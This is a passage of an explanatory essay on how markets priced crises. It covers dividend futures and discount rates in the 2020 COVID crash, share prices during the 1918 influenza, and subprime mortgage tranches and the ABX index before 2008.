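| Years 1–2 | $3.80 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| Years 3–10 | $13.70 | $13.10 | $0.60 |
| Year 11 onwards | $82.50 | $54.60 | $27.90 |
| Whole index | $100.00 | $69.60 | $30.40 |

The near-term dividends have lost half their value, but more than nine-tenths of the total fall in value comes from dividends over ten years away, which nobody expects to be smaller.

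In *Coronavirus*, Gormsen and Koijen (2020) applied the same reasoning to the real crash and estimated that the first ten years of dividends were worth about a fifth of the market. Even if companies had paid no dividends for a decade, share prices should have fallen only about 20 percent, but they fell more than 30 percent. If discount rates had not changed, investors would have had to expect dividends to drop by about 30 percent and never catch up.

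### From a futures price to a forecast

Investors in the S&P 500 can trade a separate future for the current year and for each of the next ten. Someone who buys the 2021 contract at 60 gains 5 points if that year's dividends come to 65 and loses 5 if they come to 55. Buyer and seller settle up at the end, so the price includes no interest for waiting:

futures price = expected dividend ÷ (1 + risk premium),

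where the premium covers the whole period until payment. If investors expect 60 and want 5 percent for the risk, the contract costs about 57.

A futures price therefore still mixes beliefs with dislike of risk, but it limits how far expected dividends can have fallen. Suppose investors cut their forecast by 20 percent, from 60 to 48, and the premium they want rises from 5 to 10 percent. The price then falls by 24 percent. As long as the premium has not gone down, the expected dividend can't have fallen by a larger percentage than the price. Gormsen and Koijen call this a lower bound on the change in expected growth. It requires no historical data. It does assume that investors don't demand less compensation for risk in a pandemic than before, which is about as safe as assumptions in finance get. The bound applies to the revision in expected growth, not to growth itself. If investors had expected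 dividends to grow by 12 percent over two years, a 17 percent downward revision would leave them expecting a decline of about 7 percent.

For an actual forecast, the two economists used a measure called the equity yield, which is high when the two-year future is cheap relative to the latest annual dividends:

equity yield = ½ × ln(latest dividends ÷ two-year futures price).

With dividends of 60 and a future at 50, the yield is about 9 percent. They estimated how this yield related to dividend growth over the following year, using data from 2006 to 2017 for the S&P 500, the Euro Stoxx 50 (an index of 50 large eurozone companies) and Japan's Nikkei 225. The yield accounted for 58 percent of the variation in growth. They then applied this relationship to every trading day of 2020. The data cover a short period that includes one worldwide financial crisis and no pandemic. They warn that the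 relationship might not hold.

### The estimates from January to July 2020

Dividend futures barely reacted to the lockdown of Wuhan, and growth expectations began to worsen only after Italy's lockdown, slowly at first. By 5 March share indices had lost more than 10 percent since January, while futures on the next year's dividends had lost only a few percent. On 11 March, the day of the American travel ban, the forecast for S&P 500 dividends was still down by less than 5 percent. But by 20 March the futures were more than 30 percent below their January prices for the S&P 500 and more than 40 percent below for the Euro Stoxx 50, with the largest falls at the two-year horizon.

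Gormsen and Koijen updated their paper as the crisis went on, so its headline figures depend heavily on the version:

| Estimate as of | Version | Forecast for dividends over the next year | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | March 2020 | US −28%, EU −25% | US −43%, EU −50% (two to three years ahead) |
| 8 June | June 2020 | US −9%, EU −14% | US −18%, EU −25% (two years ahead) |
| 20 July | Published, September 2020 | US −8%, EU −14% | US −17%, EU −28% (two years ahead) |

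All of these are changes from expectations in January. The later figures are less gloomy mainly because the futures recovered from April onwards.

The estimates for the whole economy are less certain. In the March version of Gormsen and Koijen's paper, a 28 percent cut in expected American dividends corresponded to a cut of only 2.6 percent in expected GDP, a ratio of more than ten to one. The published version assumes that dividends move about four times as much as GDP in downturns, and estimates that the cut in expected American GDP was close to 6 percent at its deepest, at the end of March. The same futures prices could imply a mild recession or a severe one, depending on the conversion. By 20 July, the cut in the published estimate had shrunk to 2 percent in the United States and 3 percent in the EU.

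Share prices and futures on near-term dividends diverged most clearly around the stimulus news. The S&P 500 rose almost 10 percent on 24 March, a day after the Federal Reserve announced new support and as Congress neared a deal on a relief bill. Yet futures on near-term dividends fell slightly between 20 and 26 March, so the gain in shares must have come from the value of later dividends. A rumour that Congress would bar companies taking aid from paying dividends until September could have held down the 2020 contract, but it should have mattered much less for contracts two years out.

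### The case for discount rates

Gormsen and Koijen attribute most of the initial fall in share prices to higher discount rates. From 19 February to 5 March, the S&P 500 dropped while its near-term dividends held their value, so its distant dividends must have lost value. The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 were over within about two years, and people hoped for a vaccine on a similar timescale. It would be odd for such an event to hurt the dividends of 2035 more than those of 2021. If investors were not expecting smaller distant dividends, they must have been discounting them more heavily.

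Near and distant dividends both lost value from 5 to 12 March. After that, the distant ones recovered while the nearest continued to fall. On 20 July the S&P 500 stood at 3,251, 135 points below its February peak. Lower values for the next ten years of dividends accounted for 112 of those points, so dividends beyond year 10 were worth nearly as much as before the crisis.

The futures may have been slow to react. European companies had just announced their dividends in February, and boards are reluctant to cut them, so futures traders may have taken a week or two longer than shareholders to doubt the coming payments. Such a delay would only slightly weaken the inference from the first fortnight. In the example above, halving two years of dividends lowers the index by less than 2 percent, so cuts not yet reflected in futures prices could explain only a small part of a 10 percent fall.

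The assumption about distant dividends is easier to doubt. A shareholder in a company that goes bankrupt loses the dividends of 2035 along with those of 2021, and in March many companies looked as if they might run out of cash. The futures themselves suggest some lasting damage. As late as November 2020, they priced Euro Stoxx 50 dividends for 2026 to 2028 at 20 percent below pre-pandemic levels, according to The Business Standard's *Vaccine promise stirs European dividend payout hopes*. The price alone doesn't show whether investors expected the pandemic to still be reducing European dividends eight years later or wanted a large discount for holding such long contracts.

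Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen avoided the assumption by measuring discount rates directly. They took real interest rates (rates after expected inflation) from bond and swap markets, and the risk premium from option prices. The premium for holding the S&P 500 over one year rose from 2.6 percent at the start of 2020 to 15.7 percent on 18 March. Such a rise lowers the value of every later dividend, even if investors expect calm to return by the following spring, because anyone who wants the dividends of 2035 must first hold the shares through the bad year. By 18 March the index had fallen 26 percent, and the higher premium for the first two years explained 14.3 percentage points of that. Changes in expected dividends over ten years never explained more than 4.5 points. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen also cite Landier and Thesmar, who used analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate that lower expected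 payments had reduced share values by only about 5 percent by 23 March. Analysts kept cutting those forecasts while shares recovered.

These calculations left part of the crash unexplained, and that remainder would include most changes in beliefs about distant dividends. In the abstract of their January 2025 revision, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen attribute the 2020 crash to a mix of higher risk premiums and lower expected earnings. Discount rates seem to explain at least half of the fall, but any much stronger claim depends on how one interprets the remainder.

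### The dividends that companies paid

On 2 April 2020 the S&P 500 dividend future for 2021 closed at $33.85, 47 percent below its February peak, according to Saxo's *Dividend futures suggest potential 37% downside in S&P 500*. Early in May, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Dividend Futures* (2020) calculated that futures prices implied dividends would fall from $485 billion in 2019 to about $415 billion in 2020, then take perhaps seven more years to return to the 2019 level.

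Total dividends from S&P 500 companies recovered in 2021, rising from $483 billion in 2020 to a record $511 billion (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2022). Dividends per index share had already set a record in 2020, at 0.7 percent above 2019 (Inquirer, *S&P dividend payments to investors hit record in 2020*), and were $60.40 in 2021.

A forecast of lower growth should be compared with what investors expected before the virus, not just with the year before. According to Saxo's figures, the 2021 contract peaked at about $64 in February, so 2021 dividends were roughly 5 percent below that expectation. The periods don't match exactly, but by this standard the July forecast of minus 8 percent was fairly close and the March forecast of minus 28 percent was far too low.

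European dividends really did collapse. Eurex's *Pay dividends* (2021) gives the prices of the Euro Stoxx 50 contract for 2020:

| Date | Dividend points |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | 123.30 |
| 19 March 2020 | 91.40 |
| 3 April 2020 | 52.70 |
| Final value | 83.03 |

This contract eventually settled 33 percent below its February level, so its price was still too high in the middle of the crash and much too low two weeks later. At a Eurex webinar, a forecaster from the data firm IHS Markit said they expected European dividends for 2021 to land between the 2020 and 2019 levels.

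The futures predicted dividends better in the 2008 crisis. Between July and November 2008, the two-year bound for the S&P 500 fell by up to 25 percent, and two years later dividends were about 30 percent below their previous trend. So investors in late 2008 were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

### Regulators, forced sellers and risk premiums

Much of the European collapse had little to do with growth. Regulators asked banks and insurers to stop paying dividends to conserve capital. Companies cancelled about a quarter of Euro Stoxx 50 dividends and significantly reduced another 7 percent, according to Antoine Deix, a strategist at BNP Paribas, in Eurex's *Dividend derivatives*. STOXX (2020), the index's publisher, cites an estimate that banks accounted for half of the second-quarter decline in dividends across continental Europe. When a bank is barred from paying a dividend, the money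 stays in the bank, which its shareholders still own. The price of the 2020 contract partly reflected what investors expected regulators to do, so any forecast of European GDP derived from it did too. In September, STOXX also replaced four high-paying banks and telecoms companies in the index with five companies that paid little or nothing, which lowered the index's later dividends for no economic reason.

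Thin trading is a less convincing explanation. Gormsen and Koijen show that daily volume in Euro Stoxx 50 dividend futures peaked at 100,000 contracts during the crisis, against an average of 20,000 in 2019. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 0.27 percent for the 2021 contract and about 1.2 percent for 2027. But even in a busy market, many sellers can be forced to sell. Deix describes investors who had bought short-dated dividends for a steady return and then all sold at once. Banks add to the selling pressure. CME Group, which runs the American market, explains that banks accumulate dividend risk when they sell certain investment products to clients, and often hedge it by selling futures at a discount. Even on a calm day in February 2024, the S&P 500 dividend future for 2026 was almost 15 percent below analysts' estimates.

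Gormsen and Koijen returned to the size of the risk premium in *Implied Dividend Volatility and Expected Growth*, written with Martin. The three economists used options on Euro Stoxx 50 dividends to estimate the minimum premium investors demanded. This minimum peaked at 4.5 or 6.7 percent a year, depending on how closely dividends and share prices move together. They conclude that most of the movement in dividend futures came from growth expectations. But the options hardly traded before the pandemic, and the economists present the paper mostly as a proof of concept. The true premium could also be higher than the minimum.

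### Did prices overshoot in March?

Futures prices were very probably too pessimistic about near dividends in the United States. If the premium was 6.7 percent a year there too, a price of $33.85 in early April meant an expected 2021 dividend of about $38. Companies paid $60.40. Some investors and strategists objected to the pricing at the time. On 14 April, Adinarayan and Rao (2020) reported that futures implied dividends 45 to 50 percent below analysts' forecasts as far out as 2024, which Barclays called "too harsh". Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou of JPMorgan, who had found investors complacent in February, was now surprised by their pessimism. Suhail Shaikh, a fund manager in London, had bought dividend futures and sold the share indices against them, expecting the futures to gain as much as 50 percent in three years.

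The mistake was visible at the time, and at least one investor was trading on it, but turning it into a general trading rule is harder. Buying dividend futures in the 2020 crash earned large returns, while buying the two-year S&P 500 contract at the end of November 2008 would have earned little or nothing.

An error about two years of dividends is also too small to explain a large mispricing of the index. Dividends for 2020 and 2021 were worth less than 4 percent of the S&P 500, so undervaluing them by half would lower the index by under 2 percent. Whether shares fell too far depends instead on whether a one-year premium of nearly 16 percent was excessive. Buyers at the low gained about 50 percent by August, many times the return they had demanded. But that gain doesn't prove the premium was excessive, because a fair premium also has to compensate for outcomes that did not happen, including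 a year without a vaccine or a rescue.

The rebound came almost entirely from distant dividends. Zechner, Cejnek and Randl, in *The Covid-19 Pandemic and Corporate Dividend Policy*, found that the first five years of dividends made up a much smaller part of the value of major indices after the first quarter of 2020, and still did at the end of the year. Shares jumped on news of government support while the prices of near-term dividends slipped, which fits the idea that investors had feared a financial collapse and that governments then made one less likely. If so, share prices in March may have been reasonable, given that nobody had yet promised a rescue. But news of a rescue would also have calmed an irrational panic, and dividend futures can't show which explanation is right.

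The split between payments and discount rates also means that the record price of 19 February was much easier to defend for a long-term investor than for one who might have to sell in March. An investor who meant to hold shares for decades and live on the dividends stood to lose perhaps 5 percent of the shares' value in a pandemic, provided that companies survived it. A 30 percent chance of a pandemic therefore justified marking shares down by 1.5 percent, which lower interest rates could easily have offset. An investor who had to sell in March could lose a third.

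## The stock market in the 1918 influenza pandemic and in 2020

Investors looking for a precedent in February 2020 could have found one in the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, when the disease was deadlier than COVID-19 but the stock market was calmer. In *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) estimate that influenza killed about 40 million people, or 2.1 percent of the world's population. About 550,000 of them were Americans, 0.52 percent of the country. Yet American share prices rose while the epidemic was getting worse.

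### Share prices and deaths from 1918 to 1920

The spring 1918 wave of influenza was fairly mild and made little news in the United States. A far more lethal wave reached New England in late August, and smaller ones followed in early 1919 and early 1920. *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (Velde, 2020) compared the course of the epidemic with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American industrial companies.

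| Period | Influenza in the United States | Dow Jones Industrial Average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August to 18 October 1918 | Newspapers report its arrival; deaths climb to 20,000 a week | Rises 9 percent |
| Second half of November 1918 | The epidemic wanes; the war has ended on 11 November | Falls back to its summer level |
| December 1918 to late February 1919 | Another wave in some cities | Little change |
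| Late February to late 1919 | Few deaths over the summer | Gains 50 percent in nine months |
| 1920 to mid-1921 | Last wave, in early 1920 | Falls by about half, mostly in a severe recession |

Lenders were no more alarmed than shareholders. Interest rates on short-term commercial loans in New York held steady from July to October 1918.

### Newspaper explanations for big market moves

In *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020) listed every day from January 1900 to April 2020 on which the American market rose or fell by more than 2.5 percent. These 1,143 jumps make up only 3.5 percent of trading days but account for 47 percent of the total squared variation in daily returns. To find out what people at the time thought had caused each jump, the researchers read the lead article in the next day's newspaper (or the same evening's, in the internet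 era) and sorted the journalist's explanation into one of 16 categories, such as monetary policy, the economic outlook or no explanation. They later reread all the articles from 1918 to 1920 in case they had overlooked the influenza.

They found no jump before 24 February 2020 that journalists had blamed on an epidemic. Influenza killed about 116,000 Americans in 1957–58 and 100,000 in 1968, but journalists attributed none of the ten jumps in those years to it. Of the 27 jumps between 24 February and 30 April 2020, newspapers attributed 24 to COVID-19 or the policy response. The exceptions included 4 March, when journalists credited Joe Biden's strong showing in the primary elections, and 9 March, when they blamed commodity markets.

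The 9 March example shows one weakness of the method, as oil had been falling since January partly because of the virus. Journalists can also be wrong about why prices moved, although their explanations seem to contain some information. Davis, Liu and Sheng (2021) note in *Stock Prices and Economic Activity in the Time of Coronavirus* that these explanations help predict later market volatility. The Wall Street Journal gave no explanation for seven of the 28 jumps between the armistice and the end of 1920.

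The larger problem is that the method counts only sudden moves. If the influenza had taken 7 percent off share prices over ten weeks, the average loss would have been about 0.14 percent a day, far below the threshold. The influenza could also have held back a rally on good war news, and newspapers would not have reported a gain that didn't happen. So the newspaper evidence rules out a panic in 1918 but not a moderate loss.

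### Searching for a smaller effect

Barro and colleagues looked for such a loss in annual stock returns from 27 countries between 1901 and 1929. They estimated how returns varied with each country's death rates from influenza and from combat:

change in real stock return = −13.1 × influenza death rate − 40.0 × war death rate.

This implies a return 28 percentage points lower at the worldwide influenza death rate of 2.1 percent, and 7 points lower at the American rate. The estimate is very uncertain. If influenza had no effect on returns, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 13 times in 100. The usual margin of error for the United States runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 2.

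These are also real returns, so inflation reduces them even if share prices don't move. In a calculation covering more countries, Barro and colleagues found that an influenza death rate like America's was associated with about 5 percentage points of extra inflation. The samples differ, so subtracting one figure from the other isn't strictly valid, but inflation, rather than falling share prices, may account for much of the 7-point loss.

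Burdekin (2021), in *Death and the stock market*, used monthly data from ten countries in Europe and North America and found that share prices reacted significantly and negatively to surging death rates. Eight of the ten stayed neutral in the war, which makes it less likely that battlefield news explains the result. Burdekin suggests that the effect on stock markets was more evident in 1918–19 than in 2020. This is compatible with the newspaper study because the two measure different things. In 2020, shares crashed before most of the deaths and recovered while people were still dying in large numbers, so a test that relates prices to deaths would find a weak connection despite the enormous crash.

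In *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?*, Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier (2021) make the boldest claim about the pandemic's effect on share prices. They built an equal-weighted index from the Friday prices of 149 companies on the New York Stock Exchange over 81 weeks, from September 1918 to March 1920. The correlation between the index and the death rate in 35 cities was −0.73. In a statistical model of how prices, deaths and war news affected one another, deaths explained 24 percent of the unpredictable movement in share prices after 16 weeks. War news explained less than 4 percent, and closures of schools and gathering places less than 1 percent.

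The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Deaths were very high at the start of the period and low for most of 1919, when stock prices were climbing, so anything that rose in 1919 would show a negative correlation with deaths. The last wave then coincided with the start of a severe recession. The measure of war news is also poor. It counts New York Times articles that mention the war together with words such as "casualties" or "invasion", so a report of a defeat counts the same as a report of a victory. Leaving out the first three months of 1920 also raised the share explained by deaths from 24 to 42 percent, a big change for a small cut in the sample.

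Their published version, *Stock returns and the Spanish flu, 1918–1920* (Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier, 2023), uses a different method and 131 companies. It reports that the autumn wave of 1918 lowered returns by 65.5 percent and the wave of early 1920 by 21.6 percent. These figures are reductions relative to the average return, not falls in share prices, so shares that normally gained 0.3 percent a week would still have gained about 0.1 percent a week in the autumn of 1918. An earlier draft, described in Chapman University's *The Pandemic Effect No, Not That Pandemic*, put the reductions at 57 and 33 percent.

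Read this way, the result is compatible with Velde's. Without the influenza, the Dow might have gained 16 percent by mid-October instead of 9. The evidence is too weak to establish this, but an effect of this size seems more plausible than no effect or a large one.

### Why the reaction was so much larger in 2020

The number of deaths can't explain the difference. When Baker and colleagues wrote in June 2020, the influenza had killed 14 times as large a share of Americans as COVID-19 had. By March 2021 the ratio had fallen to about three, but the crash had come a year earlier, when very few Americans had died of COVID-19.

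The age of the victims makes the puzzle harder to explain. Influenza usually kills the very young and the old, but in 1918 it also killed many people in the prime of life. Velde estimates about 300,000 excess deaths among Americans aged 20 to 60 that year alone, equal to 0.77 percent of the labour force. COVID-19 mostly killed people over 65, so a shareholder who cared only about the supply of workers should have been more worried in 1918 than in 2020.

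The war is a better explanation, though it pushed shares both up and down. Shares rose in the autumn of 1918 as the Allies advanced, which could have hidden a loss from the influenza. Government orders kept factories busy, and heavy federal borrowing supported demand. Then peace ended the orders, and shares fell in late November as the epidemic was fading. Because the war's effects overlapped with the epidemic, nobody can say confidently how the market would have responded to the influenza in peacetime.

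War also restricted the news. Governments at war censored reports of the spring wave, and the disease became known as Spanish influenza largely because newspapers in neutral Spain were free to write about it. Financial Advisor's *The Two Pandemics* suggests that war stories crowded out the influenza and that epidemiology was too young to forecast outbreaks well. But by October American investors had ample information. Public reports on business conditions from the regional Federal Reserve Banks described coal mines closing and factories short of workers. Baker and colleagues also argue that slow news should only have delayed a fall in share prices. The Dow instead rose over most of 1918 and 1919.

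The remaining explanation, how governments and the public responded to the disease, seems to matter most. In 1918 American cities closed theatres, dance halls and often saloons, for a median of 28 days. Shops stayed open, and New York only staggered business hours. On a modern scale of how strict restrictions are, from 0 to 100, no American city scored above 45 in 1918, while only four of 177 countries scored below 45 in April 2020. *Business in a Time of Spanish Influenza* (Bodenhorn 2020) attributes the lighter closures partly to the Wilson administration's unwillingness to let public safety interfere with the war.

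People also stayed home voluntarily much less in 1918 than in 2020. Velde used the fare revenues of streetcar and subway companies to estimate how much Americans cut back on travel. The largest monthly drop he found was about 20 percent, in San Francisco. In 2020, workplace attendance across the 34 countries that Davis and colleagues tracked fell by 40 percent in 11 days.

Staying at home also does more economic damage in a modern economy. Farming and manufacturing provided 61 percent of American jobs in the 1910s and provide about 10 percent now. A farm or a steel mill can keep selling when its customers avoid crowds, but a restaurant can't. Baker and colleagues therefore favour an explanation that combines compulsory closures, voluntary distancing and an economy built on services. They concede that this doesn't explain why people and governments reacted so much more strongly than before.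 They also reached their explanation by ruling out others using only a handful of pandemics, so they can't separate the effect of closures from that of voluntary caution.

### Was the calm of 1918 a mistake?

Business mostly did not turn out much worse in 1918 than share prices implied, which suggests that investors did not underreact. American industrial output fell 20 percent between July 1918 and January 1919, then rebounded almost at once. Retailers in Philadelphia lost 30 to 50 percent of their sales in October but had an exceptionally good December. Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, recorded its lowest monthly numbers of business failures ever in the last quarter of 1918. In the coal industry, labour shortages grew sharply in October, peaked in mid-November and had returned to their August level by mid-January. Mines then cut output for lack of customers, but Velde found no link between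 these cuts and how many people had died in each state.

By a rough calculation, the influenza should have lowered share prices by 3 or 4 percent, a loss that a rally on war news could easily have hidden. If the influenza had wiped out half a year's dividends, a $100 share that paid $5 a year would have lost about $2.40. Excess deaths from 1918 to 1920 removed about 1 percent of the labour force, and if this had permanently lowered dividends by 1 percent, the share would have lost another dollar.

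Economists disagree about how much the pandemic hurt the economy. In *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2020) compared American areas with more and fewer deaths and estimated that the pandemic cut manufacturing output by 18 percent, with lasting effects. Barro and colleagues put the loss of American GDP at only 1.5 percent. Velde attributes most of the recession to the end of the war, because factory employment fell furthest where it had grown most since 1917. In his data, taking deaths into account added almost nothing to that explanation in New York State but a good deal in Massachusetts. If Correia and colleagues are right, shareholders were lucky that a boom followed.

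Another hint of underreaction comes from the model that Del Angel and colleagues used in 2021, which allows deaths to affect share prices only from the following week onwards. If its result is real, investors were slow to react, and a trader could have profited by selling when deaths rose unexpectedly. But the death figures come from a compilation published in 1930, and probably no trader had them every Friday. Given the study's other problems, this is weak evidence that traders missed an opportunity.

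Investors in October 1918 could not have known that business would recover by Christmas, but they had a reason to expect it. On 6 October William Evans, a former president of the American Public Health Association, wrote in the Chicago Tribune that influenza would sweep the country "as it did in 1891". Health officials expected about 40 percent of people to catch it, whatever cities did, and thought closures could only spread out the cases. The earlier pandemic had killed about 0.08 percent of the world's population, so it was a very poor guide to the number of deaths, but a much better one to how long business would suffer. The market's calm looks like a reasonable judgment about profits, although we can't tell from prices whether investors made that judgment or were just thinking about the war.

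By February 2020 the record was even more reassuring. Davis and colleagues note that the WHO had declared five international health emergencies from 2009 until the one for COVID-19, and none had led to a crash. They conclude that investors could reasonably have expected a modest effect. Even an investor who had known that COVID-19 would kill 0.18 percent of Americans by March 2021, and had applied the relationship that Barro and colleagues found for 1918, would have forecast a loss of only about 2.4 percent.

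## Market prices of subprime mortgage and housing risk before 2008

American house prices fell over years, whereas epidemics spread within weeks, and from 2006 investors could trade insurance on the loans most exposed to the fall. The delay in repricing is therefore easier to time than in 1918 or 2020. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) reports that house prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and had fallen more than 30 percent by the end of 2011. The S&P 500 kept rising until October 2007.

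### From home loans to AAA securities

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with weak credit or on unusually risky terms. Most subprime loans of 2006 and 2007 began with a low interest rate that rose after two or three years. Borrowers planned to refinance before then, which they could do only if their houses held their value, so both lenders and borrowers were betting on house prices. The higher payments caused few of the foreclosures that followed. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found that 84 percent of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 still had their original monthly payment when they first fell behind.

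Lenders sold most of these loans to banks, which pooled thousands of them and issued securities backed by the borrowers' payments. The banks cut each pool into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. For example, a pool of $100 in loans might have a junior tranche of $5, a middle tranche of $15 and a senior tranche of $80, with lenders recovering half of every loan that defaults.

| Share of loans that default | Loss to the pool | Junior tranche loses | Middle tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
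|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4 | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $15 | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| 50% | $25 | $5 | $15 | $5 |

Because the senior tranche was safe until 40 percent of the borrowers had defaulted, rating agencies could give it AAA, their highest grade, even though every underlying loan was risky.

The safety of a senior tranche depends on whether borrowers default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives the example of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a senior tranche that fails only if both do. The tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing if the defaults are independent, but a 10 percent chance, the same as either bond, if the bonds always default together. A nationwide fall in house prices makes mortgages more likely to default together, and the rating models gave such a fall little weight.

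Banks then pooled middle tranches from many deals and sliced them again into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Rating agencies gave much of this debt AAA ratings too. Suppose a CDO holds $100 of middle tranches like the one above, and its own $75 senior tranche takes losses only after the CDO has lost $25. If every mortgage pool loses $15, each middle tranche loses two-thirds of its value. The CDO's senior tranche then loses about $42 of its $75, while the senior tranches of the original pools lose nothing.

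Actual losses followed this pattern. Foote and colleagues note that the top tranches of mortgage securities did much better than the top tranches of CDOs, although subprime loans backed both and the same banks built them. Merrill Lynch's 2007 CDOs were among the worst. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches fell to "junk" (below investment grade). By then, about 60 percent of such repackaged securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

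*Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) traces the losses on a $2.6 billion pool that Morgan Stanley securitized in 2006. AAA tranches made up 81 percent of the pool. The tranche rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade, made up only about 1 percent and began to lose money once losses passed 2.8 percent of the pool. Losses wiped it out in August 2008 and, by February 2010, had wiped out every tranche below AAA, including one rated AA+.

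### Insurance on mortgage securities

Investors who expected house prices to fall had few ways to profit from it, because nobody can easily sell a house they don't own. Credit default swaps gave them a way to do so. The seller of a swap covers the losses on a bond in return for a regular premium. The buyer doesn't need to own the bond, so they can use a swap simply to bet on default.

In January 2006 a group of dealers launched the ABX index, which tracks the price of such insurance. Each version covers 20 tranches with the same original rating, from deals issued in the same half-year. The premium is fixed for the life of the contract, so an upfront payment changes instead as investors' fears change. At an index price of 95, insuring $100 of tranches costs $5 upfront plus the premium. At 62 the upfront payment is $38, and anyone who bought the insurance when the index was near 100 has made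 a profit of about $38 per $100 insured.

The ABX gave a public daily price for the risk of subprime default. Banks and funds also used it to value the mortgage securities on their books.

### Which prices fell first

The two BBB- prices in the table are for tranches issued in the second half of 2006. Ritholtz (2007) quoted them from Bloomberg in *How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?*

| Date | Market | What happened |
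|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Homebuilder shares | Peak, then lose more than a third within a year |
| May 2006 | House-price futures | Start trading, at prices that imply falling house prices |
| February 2007 | Bank shares | Peak |
| 27 February 2007 | ABX, BBB- tranches | Low of 62.25 |
| June 2007 | ABX, BBB- tranches | New low of 62.12, after a rebound in the spring |
| July 2007 | ABX, AAA tranches | New contract carries an annual premium of 0.76 percent, against 0.09 percent in January's |
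| 9 August 2007 | Loans between banks | Cost jumps relative to expected central bank rates |
| 9 October 2007 | S&P 500 | Record close of 1,565 |
| March 2009 | S&P 500 | Low, 57 percent below the record |

Markets close to the risk moved long before the broad index. Homebuilder stocks peaked more than two years before the S&P 500. Seven months before the S&P 500 peaked, the lowest-rated subprime tranches had lost over a third of their value, and two months before, banks began to distrust one another. Bad news about subprime lending also came early. The February fall in the ABX came with the first subprime write-downs by a bank, and New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy on 2 April, as *The Subprime Meltdown* recounts.

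Not all of the early price moves reflected fear of a financial crisis. A homebuilder's profits depend on how many houses it sells next year, and sales usually slow before prices fall. Its shares can therefore halve without a single mortgage default, much as copper fell in January 2020 because Chinese factories were idle. House-price futures were a more direct measure of housing risk, but they were thinly traded and implied only mild declines compared with what followed.

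Homebuilder stocks also gave a signal to sell the S&P 500 far too early. Someone who sold the index when they peaked in July 2005 missed a gain of about 25 percent, and the index did not fall below the selling price until July 2008. The ABX gave better timing, but the S&P 500 still rose about 12 percent between 27 February and 9 October 2007.

Shareholders' optimism is harder to excuse from August 2007 onward. Early that month, banks paid about 0.1 percentage points more for a three-month loan than the expected overnight rate. By early September they paid almost a full point more. The cost of insuring financial companies' debt had also jumped that summer. Boyarchenko (2011), in *Ambiguity Shifts and the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, attributes part of the jump to investors' mistrust of the information they were getting about these companies. Shareholders could see both prices and still pushed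 the S&P 500 to a record in October. But the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates by half a point in September, and lower rates support shares, as they did in February 2020. Direct losses on subprime loans were also small relative to the value of all American companies. To justify a much lower S&P 500 in October 2007, an investor had to expect those losses to bring down large banks, and the ABX did not measure that risk.

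### Was the ABX itself late?

Investors in BBB- tranches reacted long before shareholders did, but still far too little. Saleuddin and Jansson found that only three of the BBB and BBB- tranches in the 80 ABX deals had any principal left in 2020. For each $100 insured, an investor who bought insurance on the BBB- index in June 2007, after it had already fallen to 62, paid about $38 plus a few dollars a year and eventually collected close to $100.

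Evidence for this was available at the time. In the same month, analysts at UBS projected that the loans behind this index would lose 11.7 percent on average, and losses of less than 5 percent of a pool were usually enough to wipe out a BBB tranche. Borrowers' interest payments gave some extra protection, but the UBS figures implied that most of these tranches would become worthless, while the index still priced them at 62. By October 2007 investors had adjusted, and the tranches were worth little more than the interest they would pay before being wiped out. Saleuddin and Jansson consider the reaction rational and timely, which seems right for the autumn but too generous for the first half of the year.

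Some investors who bought the insurance lost money on it, which helps explain why more did not buy it. In the spring the ABX recovered from its February low, and a Bear Stearns hedge fund that had bet against it lost money on the rebound, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in *Bear's Benighted Bearish Bear-Market Bet* (Salmon, 2007). The fund also lost money betting that CDOs would hold their value. By June it was in deep trouble, although it had been right about subprime loans in February. The hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry kept their bets against subprime mortgages and earned billions. Foote and colleagues point out that both had little or no previous experience with mortgages.

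The index was a year old, so no one could have tested a trading rule on earlier data. Buying insurance in early 2007 was a very good bet on a single event. This is weaker evidence against market efficiency than the VIX futures rule, which worked in both 2008 and 2020.

### What securitization managers did with their own houses

According to one popular account of the crisis, people inside the business knew the securities were bad and sold them to outsiders. If so, the information existed, but bad incentives kept it out of prices. Cheng and colleagues tested this account by checking what insiders did with their own money.

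Researchers took names from the attendance list of the securitization industry's largest conference in 2006 and used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, lenders and hedge funds, the people responsible for pricing mortgage tranches. The researchers compared them with a random sample of lawyers outside real estate and with stock analysts who covered S&P 500 companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked at similar firms and probably received similar bonuses.

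Managers who expected a crash could have sold homes before 2007. Because moving house is expensive and a crash is hard to time, Cheng and colleagues also looked for a milder form of awareness, which was whether managers avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006. The managers did neither, and instead added to their exposure in those years, mainly by buying second homes and swapping their houses for more expensive ones. The difference from the comparison groups was larger in Southern California, where the boom was stronger, than around New York. The managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either group, and after the crash the managers sold many of the houses they had bought during the boom.

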